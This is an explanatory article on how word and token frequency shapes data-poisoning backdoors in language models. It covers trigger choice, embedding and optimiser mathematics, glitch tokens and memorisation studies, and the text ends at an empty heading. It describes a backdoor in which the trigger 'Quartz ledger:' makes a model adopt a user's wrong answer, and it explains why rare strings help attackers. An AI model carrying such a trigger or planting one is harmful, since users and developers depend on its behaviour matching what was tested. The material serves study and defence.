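# How word frequency affects the learning and detection of backdoor triggers in language models

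## What is a backdoor trigger, and why does it matter how often its words occur?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model learns during training and shows only when a particular string or pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The output or action that follows is the payload. Someone who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload, a practice known as data poisoning. Word frequency matters because a language model learns which text usually follows which. If the trigger is a common string, the attacker's examples have to compete with the many ordinary examples that contain it, whereas a string that nobody uses has no ordinary examples to compete with.

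### Tokens, training and triggers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. One widespread method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

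A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Most of this happens in pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the initial stage and the one that takes the most computing power. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as further training on data for a specific task or domain.

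An attacker can poison a model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, and Anthropic points out that anyone can publish a page that may end up in it. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers know less about how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data this way.

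*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to whatever the user had suggested. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

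The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For Khilar, this is the share of triggered test questions on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 in these models, and a stealthy backdoor keeps it at that level because the owner would notice a drop.

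Attack success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because the payloads differ. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues counted how often a triggered model switched from English to German. In another, the payload was gibberish, which has no natural yes-or-no test, so they measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity (roughly, how improbable each token is).

### The long tail of words

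Word frequencies in any large body of text are extremely uneven. Zipf's law, which bears the name of the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes the pattern. Rank the words from the commonest down, and a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of N words, the word of rank k takes up this share of the text:

p(k) = 1/(k·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

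Dividing by H makes the shares add up to one. For an idealised vocabulary of 100,000 words, H is about 12.1, and the most common word makes up about 8.3% of all text. The table lists the formula's results by rank. Its last column gives the expected number of occurrences in 260 billion tokens, the size of the largest training corpus that Souly and colleagues used, assuming every word is one token.

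| Rank of word | Occurrences per million tokens | Occurrences in 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,700 | 21.5 billion |
| 10 | 8,270 | 2.15 billion |
| 100 | 827 | 215 million |
| 1,000 | 83 | 21.5 million |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 2.15 million |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 215,000 |

The 100 most common words make up about 43% of this imaginary text. The 90,000 words beyond rank 10,000, called the long tail, are each rare but together make up 19% of it.

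Real text follows the formula loosely. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the words, compared with 8.3% in the idealised vocabulary, and "of" makes up slightly over 3.5%, compared with 4.1%. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) calls even the simplest form of the law a remarkably good approximation for many corpora. But *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and the best version passed a formal test for only a little over 40% of them.

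The misfit matters most for rare words, where an attacker is likely to look for a trigger. *Adam's Law* (2026), a study of text frequency and language models, finds that Zipf's law is accurate for most of the vocabulary but less so for very rare tokens. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, a study of how new words enter texts, describes a second, steeper slope among very rare words, with an exponent above two rather than roughly one. The estimate in the last row of the table is therefore probably too high. If the exponent were exactly two from rank 10,000 onwards, the word at rank 100,000 would occur about 24,000 times in 260 billion tokens.

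That is still 24,000 ordinary examples of how people use the word. An experimenter who uses "rare" for both an uncommon word and a string that never appears in ordinary text is grouping very different conditions together.

Absent strings are also easy to find. The main models in Khilar's experiments have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 billion billion different sequences of four tokens. A corpus of 260 billion tokens can contain at most 260 billion of them, or about one in 22 million. Many of the missing sequences are nonsense, but a trigger doesn't have to make sense, and an attacker can build one from common words.

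Token frequencies also have a long tail. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the frequencies of subword tokens as still typically Zipf-like. Measuring them exactly requires both the tokeniser and the training corpus, which are public for Pythia, a family of open research models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted Pythia's tokens in its pretraining corpus, The Pile, and expressed each count per million tokens.

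Rare tokens tend to be longer than common ones, and more of them start with a capital letter because they are names. If a rare word makes a better trigger than a common one, its length or capital letter could be part of the reason. When Bayat Makou and colleagues restricted their pool to lowercase words, only 97 tokens remained in the rarest band of their main range, while each of the four other bands still had 703 even after the researchers had matched them for length.

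### Three ways to count a trigger

"A frequent trigger" can mean at least three things. The background frequency is how often the trigger occurs in the clean training data, without the payload. The poison count is the number of training examples that pair the trigger with the payload. The component frequency is how often the trigger's individual tokens occur anywhere in the training data.

An invented corpus has 10,000 clean documents of 100 tokens each, or one million tokens in total, and every word is one token. An attacker adds 220 poisoned documents of the same length to plant three backdoors. Each poisoned document contains the trigger for one of the backdoors, and that trigger appears once.

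| Trigger | Background frequency | Poison count | Component frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "however" | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| "lantern" | 3 | 200 | 203 |
| "of the and" | 0 | 10 | about 30,000 ("of"), 60,000 ("the") and 28,000 ("and") |

The trigger "however" has the highest background frequency of the three. "Lantern" has the highest poison count, with twenty times as many poisoned documents as either of the others. "Of the and" has the highest component frequency, although no clean document contains the phrase.

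A fourth number, the poisoning rate, is the poison count as a share of all the training data. For "lantern" it is 200 out of 10,220 documents, or about 2%. (The share of tokens is the same here only because all the documents are equally long.) Suppose the developer adds another 10,000 clean documents of the same kind. The poisoning rate for "lantern" falls to about 1% and its background frequency doubles to 6, but the poison count is still 200. Only experiments can show which of these numbers determines whether the model learns the backdoor. In the best-known result, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models of very different sizes, which suggests that the count matters more than the rate.

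Component frequency is the easiest of these to overlook, because it depends on the tokeniser. In Khilar's models, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits into four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon), and another trigger, "Pelican dossier:", splits into seven. Hardly anybody writes "Quartz ledger:", but its last token, the colon, appears in almost every kind of text.

How often a trigger's words occur can decide whether an attack works. In the trigger "of the and", the last token has ten poisoned uses and some 28,000 ordinary ones, so a model has to learn the combination of words rather than rely on "and" alone. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) poisoned models that read DNA sequences. One trigger never activated in one of their models, and they attributed this to the trigger's final token, which was among the most frequent in the corpus.

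A backdoor may also respond to strings that resemble its trigger. When Koilakos and colleagues changed one random letter of the DNA trigger, the backdoors still fired on between 26% and 86% of prompts, depending on the model and the trigger. Measuring a trigger's background frequency by counting exact matches can therefore miss some ordinary text that the backdoor may respond to.

### What rarity gives the attacker, and what it may cost

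Suppose a model predicts the payload from the trigger string alone and its predictions match the proportions in its training data. In the invented corpus, ten of the 410 examples of "however" lead to the payload, so the model would give the payload a probability of about 2.4%. The probability would be 98.5% for "lantern" (200 of 203 examples) and 100% for "of the and" (ten of ten), even though the attacker used no more documents for "of the and" than for "however". Real models also use the surrounding context, and ten examples may be too few for them to learn anything, but the arithmetic shows why a string with few natural uses is attractive to an attacker, since the training data contains little evidence against the payload.

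Another reason for an attacker to prefer rare strings is that users are unlikely to type them by accident. NIST's glossary states that the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment for this kind of attack to be effective. If "however" triggered gibberish, every user who typed the word would set it off, and the developer would soon find out. Words that are rare in use are usually rare in the training data too, but not always. A word that is rare on the web may be routine in the hospital or law office where the model is deployed.

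But the same rarity may make the trigger easier to detect. The poisoned documents raise the number of occurrences of "lantern" from 3 to 203, which a word count could reveal. They raise "however" from 400 to 410, but such a count would vary by about 20 between samples of text by chance alone.

Something similar may hold for a defender who has only the finished model. Khilar's method searches the weights for traces of a trigger's tokens, and Khilar reports that it works least well on triggers made of common tokens. Khilar also cites a theoretical result by Xian and colleagues that a backdoor reduces performance on clean inputs more when there is more clean data around the trigger. A common trigger is then harder to plant without reducing that performance and harder to find afterwards.

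The trigger "of the and" fits neither description neatly. It has no natural uses to compete with the payload, and none of its words would look odd in a list of word counts. But a defender who counted three-word sequences would find it immediately, and the model may fail to learn it because its last word is so common.

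## How does a model learn a token it rarely sees?

A model with a backdoor has to recognise the trigger in its input but never has to write it. In Khilar's experiments, the user's text contains "Quartz ledger:" and the model produces only the answer that follows. Recognising a token and predicting it depend on different weights, which training adjusts on different occasions. Most research on rare tokens measures how well models predict them. The results apply directly to a payload that contains rare words, but extending them to a trigger requires an inference.

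### Input rows and output rows

A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. When a token appears in the input, the model looks up the token's row, called its input embedding, and passes it to the rest of the network. The network condenses the text so far into another list of numbers, h. To predict the next token, the model multiplies h by each row of a second table, which also has one row per token. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

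Training tries to reduce the loss, which for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient measures how the loss changes when a weight changes, and the training algorithm moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For row i of the output table, the gradient is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)·h

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i, and yᵢ is 1 if token i actually comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives a rare token a probability of 0.001 and the token does come next. The factor in brackets is then −0.999, and the row moves strongly towards h. When some other token comes next, the factor is 0.001 and the row moves slightly away from h. Every output row therefore receives a gradient at every prediction, even if its token never occurs.

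An input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived this rule for an older type of network and concluded that training updates the input rows of rare words only a few times. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, one occurrence of a token can affect every later prediction in the same text, so its row can receive gradients from all of them.

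If a trigger is a single token that never appears in ordinary text, all the gradients for its input embedding come from the poisoned documents. The tokens in the trigger "Quartz ledger:" also appear in ordinary text, which helps shape their embeddings, so the model has to learn the combination in its later layers.

Some models save memory by using one table for both input and output embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the models that share a table, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that keep two. Each row of a shared table receives the sum of the input and output gradients, so a token's input embedding changes even in training steps where the token doesn't appear. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that shared tables are more similar to the output tables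 of comparable two-table models than to the input tables. They traced this to the output gradients, which dominate early in training, and reduced the effect by rescaling the input gradients.

An unseen token in a shared table therefore doesn't keep its random starting values. Each prediction pushes its row away from h, and the rows of all other unseen tokens get much the same push. These rows may end up pointing in similar directions, which would make the tokens harder for the model to tell apart in the input.

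### What one occurrence does

The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weight. Developers average the gradient over a batch of text. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of 65,536 tokens in its experiments. If a token appears once in such a batch, averaging divides the gradient from that occurrence by 65,536, so gradient descent moves the token's input row very little.

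Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or with its close relative AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

weight ← weight − η·m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero, but this correction fades early in training.)

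The effect of a single occurrence is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Let β₁ be 0.9 and β₂ be 0.95, the values that Chung and Kim (2025) used in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. Suppose the token has been absent for so long that m and v have decayed to almost nothing, and that ε is negligible. When the token occurs once, m becomes 0.1g and v becomes 0.05g². Each coordinate of its input row then moves by

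η·0.1·|g|/√(0.05·g²) = 0.447η

The size of the gradient cancels out, so only its sign affects the update. The row keeps moving after the batch has passed because m and v are still nonzero. At each further step, m shrinks by a factor of 0.9 but √v by only 0.975, so each movement is about 0.923 times the one before. The movements total 0.447η/(1 − 0.923), or about 5.8η.

| Step, counting the occurrence as 1 | Movement in this step | Total movement so far |
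|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45η | 0.45η |
| 2 | 0.41η | 0.86η |
| 10 | 0.22η | 3.2η |
| 30 | 0.04η | 5.3η |
| 100 | almost 0 | 5.8η |

The result depends heavily on β₂. When β₂ is 0.999, the default that Kingma and Ba recommend, the same occurrence moves each coordinate by 3.2η immediately and by about 32η in total.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, a movement of 5.8η is about 0.00175. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, started training with random embedding values of around 0.02, so about a dozen occurrences could move a coordinate by that amount if their gradients all had the same sign. By this estimate, a few dozen poisoned documents could give an unused token a distinctive input row. A backdoor also requires the rest of the network to learn to connect that row to the payload, and training on ordinary text keeps changing the network's shared weights.

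Two of the assumptions can fail in large training runs. In a batch of four million tokens, a word that occurs once per million tokens appears about four times per step, so it is rarely absent. To be absent for 100 steps on average, a token has to occur less than once per 400 million tokens, or fewer than about 650 times in a corpus of 260 billion. A token that occurs only once in each of 250 poisoned documents would be rare enough.

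The other problem is ε, which is commonly set to 10⁻⁸. √v equals this when the gradient averaged over the batch is about 4.5·10⁻⁸, which in a batch of four million tokens corresponds to a gradient of about 0.18 from the token's single occurrence. For smaller gradients, ε is the larger term in the denominator, and Adam's step shrinks with the gradient much as in plain gradient descent. The advantage Adam gives rare tokens could therefore be much weaker in very large batches than the calculation suggests.

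### How weight decay shrinks an unseen row

Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. In its usual AdamW form, each step subtracts ηλ times the weight, where λ is the decay coefficient. An input row without any gradient is then left with the following share of its original length after T steps:

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the row loses 0.003% of its length per step, or about 26% over 10,000 steps and 95% over 100,000. These figures are also idealised, because real training runs lower the learning rate over time. The row keeps its direction because all its coordinates shrink by the same proportion.

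Each occurrence of the token offsets some of the decay. If a token occurs once every T steps and its gradient always has the same sign, each coordinate of its input row gains 5.8η per occurrence and loses roughly ηλT times its value between occurrences. The gain and loss balance when the coordinate equals 5.8/(λT). With λ = 0.1, that is about 0.058 for a token that occurs every 1,000 steps and about 0.006 for one that occurs every 10,000. Real gradients partly cancel out, so real rows should be shorter than this estimate, but the calculation explains why rarer tokens would tend to have shorter input rows.

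Developers differ in whether they let weight decay shrink the embedding rows of absent tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that Pythia and the related GPT-NeoX apply decay only to weights that the current batch uses, so the rows of absent tokens don't shrink. The first version of OLMo, an open research model, used no weight decay. Version 1.7 applied it to the embeddings, and the input rows of its untrained tokens were close to zero. Ferbach and colleagues exempt embeddings from decay.

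### Experiments on predicting rare tokens

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with gradient descent and with Adam. They sorted the tokens it had to predict into groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them.

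To check that frequency caused the gap, they reproduced it in image recognition, where the two optimisers usually perform similarly. They took ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by adding a small barcode to the corner of existing images. Gradient descent learned the ten common classes but almost nothing about the rare ones, while Adam learned both. The gap also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so it can't be due to small batches that happen to miss the rare classes.

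Kunstner and colleagues explain the result with a toy model in which each class k has its own weight and makes up a share πₖ of the data. With a step size of α, gradient descent reduces the distance between the weight and its best value to this share of the original distance after t steps:

(1 − απₖ)ᵗ

The developer can't fix this by raising the learning rate α, because training becomes unstable on the most common class when α is much larger than 1/π₁, where π₁ is that class's frequency. If α is exactly 1/π₁, the weight for the most common class reaches its best value in one step, while the weight for a class that is 1,000 times rarer needs 693 steps to get halfway to its own. An optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient, which is roughly what Adam does, moves both weights equally fast.

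The classes in these experiments are outputs, so the work shows that Adam helps a model predict rare tokens. Adam probably also helps a model recognise rare tokens in its input, because it updates the input embeddings by the same rule, but the experiments don't measure that.

Token frequency still affects learning under Adam. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained OpenELM and Qwen2 models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with different amounts of weight decay (λ). The models learned frequent tokens faster, and the gap grew as weight decay increased. When λ rose from 0 to 1, the average training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while an average that counts every vocabulary token equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. A developer who tracks only the ordinary average would therefore miss most of the harm to rare tokens.

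A decay coefficient of 1 is far above the common value of 0.1, but Pinto and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.00005. The product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, ηλ, determines how fast a row shrinks, so a run with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 shrinks rows as fast as their setting would at λ = 0.6. The effect near that level is moderate, with an equally weighted loss of 0.090 at λ = 0.5. Accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71% over the whole range, so the models still picked the right token nearly every time but were less confident about it. These results are on training text that the models had almost memorized, whereas pretraining normally shows a model most texts only once or a few times.

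Chung and Kim worked under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 85 million non-embedding parameters on about 7.5 billion tokens of educational web text and varied the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. Going from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words by about 0.1 but raised the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4. The probability that the model typically assigned to the correct rare word therefore fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000. A larger model with 450 million parameters showed the same pattern, with the rare-word loss rising from 9.7 to 12.8.

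A likely reason is that a small vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words, while a large one may give it a token of its own with very few training examples. Either could make a trigger easier or harder to learn. Shared pieces have well-trained input rows, but ordinary text competes with the poisoned examples to shape them. A separate token starts with a poorly trained row, which poisoned examples can shape with little competition. Chung and Kim measured only predictions, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

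### Rare tokens inside the network

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons (single computing units) that specialise in rare tokens in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models. They replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its average and measured how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons in the last MLP layer had an unusually large influence on this loss. They found no such group when they ran the same test on common tokens.

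These neurons tend to be active together, but Liu and colleagues conclude that they don't form a separate module and that rare tokens reach them by the same routes as common ones. The evidence on routes is fairly clear, because switching off any single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, had only a small effect on the neurons. The evidence against a module is weaker, because rare-token neurons scored higher on the clustering measure than randomly chosen neurons in all five models, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Another study, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), describes the neurons as appearing in distinct phases of training, whereas Liu and colleagues describe a gradual process.

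Both studies concern the prediction of rare tokens, but Liu and colleagues excluded the very rarest tokens, whose behaviour was erratic. A trigger that almost never occurs in clean text would be among those excluded.

Copying tests come closer to what a trigger requires. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave models a sequence of random tokens, then some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the first sequence again. The model had to produce the token that had followed that start the first time. This requires both recognising the repeated tokens and producing the right next one, so a failure could come from either step.

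The rarer a token was, the less accurately Pythia models copied it. Niu and colleagues estimated a token's frequency from its position in the tokeniser's vocabulary, because counting every token in the training data takes a lot of computation. Byte-pair encoding adds common tokens first, so a high position suggests a rare token. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. That model also learned to copy frequent tokens earlier in training, and the gap between frequent and rare tokens later narrowed but did not disappear.

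Frequency may not be the whole explanation. Complete, common English words gave accuracies of 98.6% to 99.9%, higher than for any range of vocabulary positions, including the lowest. The ranges also contained word fragments, which may be harder to copy for reasons other than rarity.

Bayat Makou and colleagues took their frequencies from the training data itself and removed this complication by using only complete words. All their models except the smallest copied with at least 92.9% accuracy. They then searched each model for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that is enough to do the task. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But a circuit found with tokens of one frequency also worked at the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

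A model therefore seems to need no special mechanism for moderately rare words. A rare trigger could probably use the same connections as a common one, once its tokens have usable input embeddings. But the main comparison left out the rarest words, and copying a token is simpler than changing behaviour in response to it.

### Tokens that training has missed

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly occur in its training data, because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause strange behaviour. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's tokeniser. The model GPT-J uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J, compared with 67 in the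 largest GPT-2 model.

Land and Bartolo used each model's weights to find tokens that were probably under-trained. In models with separate input and output embedding tables, they measured the length of each token's input row, which is small for tokens that rarely appeared in training. In models with one shared table, they compared each row with the rows of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary met this standard.

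Because OLMo's training data is public, the method could be checked against actual token counts. The length of a token's input embedding correlated strongly with how often the token occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude. Of the 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were among the 2% that the method had picked out.

The correlation is directly relevant to triggers because it concerns input rows, which a model needs to recognise a token. The repetition test is less directly relevant, since a model may recognise a token that it can't write. Land and Bartolo point out that some special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, appear only in inputs. A model can respond to such a marker without ever producing it, and a backdoor only requires the model to respond to the trigger in the same way.

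More recent models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. On average, 14.88% of tokens failed. This is much higher than Land and Bartolo's figure, mainly because the test is broader. A model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen many times, so the higher figure doesn't measure rarity. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitches in the later Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

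Tang and colleagues fixed 85.10% of the glitches without changing any weights, by replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. The models could evidently handle the strings, so the problem lay in how they processed the particular token. If a model has learned to respond to one rare token as a backdoor trigger, the same text split into different tokens might not activate the payload, although Tang and colleagues didn't test any backdoors.

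## How many repetitions does it take to memorise a rare sequence?

In experiments, models have needed from one repetition to more than a hundred to memorise a rare sequence, depending on the model, the text and the definition of memorisation. This matters for backdoors because a poisoned example is a rare sequence that the model sees only as often as the attacker plants it. But most of this research tests whether a model can repeat a text, whereas a backdoor has to work in texts the model has never seen.

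### Tests of memorisation

The strictest common test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it continues the text word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the first 32 tokens as the prompt and requires the next 32 to match exactly. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time would therefore pass only about 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

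Other tests, such as the model's average accuracy over the text or its loss on the continuation, measure partial learning. But a model can score well on all of these tests without memorising anything, because some texts are easy to guess. For example, it can continue a list of ascending numbers that it has never seen.

Counterfactual memorisation avoids this problem. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines it as the change in a model's predictions on an example when that example is part of the training data. This definition comes closest to measuring the difference that poisoned examples make, which is what matters for a backdoor. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train models with and without the example.

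### Canaries and the long tail

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied memorisation by planting canaries, made-up strings such as social security numbers or email addresses, in training data. After training, they checked whether the model could produce them. Because they chose how often each canary occurred, they could measure the effect of repetition directly. *Hubble* (2025) does this on a larger scale, with test passages that occur between 0 and 256 times in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

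Carlini and colleagues found that the probability of a model memorising a sequence rises roughly log-linearly with the number of times it is repeated. Going from 1 copy to 10 therefore raises the probability about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that models may need to memorise examples to fit the long tail of their data. If a word occurs in only one training document, the model has no second example to help it learn a general rule. It can handle the word later only if it has kept something specific to that document.

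Kandpal and colleagues studied facts instead of exact text. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kandpal's group found a clear relationship between how often two named entities occur together in the training data and how well a model can connect them.

### Repeated passages in ordinary training data

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 98% of them from educational web pages. The rest came from public-domain books and included passages that occurred between 1 and 128 times, with 500 different passages at each count. The researchers prompted the models with the first 500 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original text.

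The table gives two of their measures. Overlap is the length of the longest series of tokens that the output and the original share in the same order, as a fraction of the original's length. Two unrelated passages score about 0.18. Perplexity is measured on the true continuation, and its lowest possible value is 1.

| Copies in training data | Overlap, 1B model | Overlap, 8B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 8B model |
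|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

After eight copies, the outputs overlap with the originals hardly more than unrelated text does, but the probability that the 8B model typically gives each correct token has risen from about 6% to 29%. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would miss this learning.

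Exact reproduction also starts late and then grows quickly. With a 50-token prompt, no model reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage it had seen fewer than eight times. At eight copies, the 8B model did this for 2 of the 500 passages. At 128 copies, it reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of them.

Larger batches also led to more memorisation when Xu and colleagues trained 1B models on the same number of tokens with batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. The effect was strongest for passages with more than 32 copies, where the overlap differed by up to 0.15. One possible reason is that smaller batches mean more weight updates from other text between two copies of a passage, but the experiment didn't test this.

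### Meta-memorisation

Book passages have grammar and meaning, so a model may seem to memorise them faster simply because it has become better at guessing. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) ruled this out in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by using random data. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits and trained models to predict each next bit. The frequencies of the sequences followed Zipf's law.

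Some of the models had 12 layers and others had one. The 12-layer models trained for 200,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. By the formula for Zipf's law, the most common sequence appeared about 4.2 million times during their training and the rarest about 42 times.

A sequence counted as memorised once the model correctly predicted at least 90% of its bits, averaged over all positions. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the first few bits aren't enough to identify the sequence. Identifying one of 100,000 random sequences takes about 17 bits, and a model that guesses those at random and predicts the rest correctly scores 91.5% on average.

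Nguyen and colleagues counted how many times each sequence appeared in training before the model memorised it. Rarer sequences needed fewer appearances. The number fell as k^(−α), where k is the sequence's rank and α was about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models. A sequence 100 times rarer therefore needed about 25 times fewer appearances in the 12-layer models and 50 times fewer in the one-layer models. The exponent was the same for small and large models of each type, but in larger models the trend continued to rarer sequences.

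The explanation is that the models memorise rarer sequences later in training, when they have become better at memorising. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation. They estimate how fast the ability grows by letting r(t) be the number of bits that the model stores per presentation at training step t. If R(t) is the sum of r over all steps up to t, and pₖ is the share of presentations that go to sequence k, the model memorises that sequence at the step τₖ where

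pₖ·R(τₖ) ≈ 100 bits

Now suppose that r(t) grows as t^β, so that R(t) grows as t^(β+1). The share pₖ falls as k^(−ρ), where ρ is the exponent of the rank-frequency law. The number of presentations up to step τₖ is proportional to pₖ·τₖ and falls as k^(−α), so τₖ must grow as k^(ρ−α). Substituting both into the equation gives

k^(−ρ) · k^((ρ−α)(β+1)) = constant

The left side can be constant only if the exponents cancel, so (ρ−α)(β+1) = ρ, and therefore

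β = α/(ρ−α)

Under Zipf's law ρ is 1, so β is about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. Doubling the training time would then multiply the bits stored per presentation by about 5 in the 12-layer models and 51 in the one-layer models. The one-layer estimates are very uncertain because α is close to ρ. An α of 0.80 would give a β of 4, and 0.90 would give 9. The derivation also assumes many presentations per sequence, so it does not hold for sequences that a model learns after one or two.

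Part of the trend among the most common sequences may come from how presentations are counted. The most common sequence appears about 21 times in each batch of 256, but these presentations all contribute to a single weight update.

Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing sequences of equal rank. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. Sequences of the same rank needed fewer presentations than before, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

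The model lost the old sequences after the switch. But it recalled them better than chance when the researchers restored the old weights of the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and kept the new attention weights. This suggests that the MLP layers store the sequences, while the attention heads learn a reusable way to supply information about which sequence is in the input.

An earlier experiment found a similar speed-up in a model that had already trained on ordinary text. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters on strings of 1,024 random letters, one string after another. The model needed 29 passes to memorise the first string with 99% accuracy, but only 8 to memorise a new string after it had memorised 15 others.

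It is less clear how much meta-memorisation matters in ordinary pretraining. Kiyomaru and colleagues found that models are more likely to retain sequences from late in training (cited by Xu and colleagues), whereas Biderman and colleagues found that position in training makes no difference (cited by Prashanth and colleagues). Meta-memorisation also gives an attacker no reason to prefer a rare trigger to a common one. In Nguyen's experiments, a rare sequence needed fewer presentations because of when the model learned it, and common sequences also became easier to learn after the switch.

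### Frequent tokens and frequent sequences

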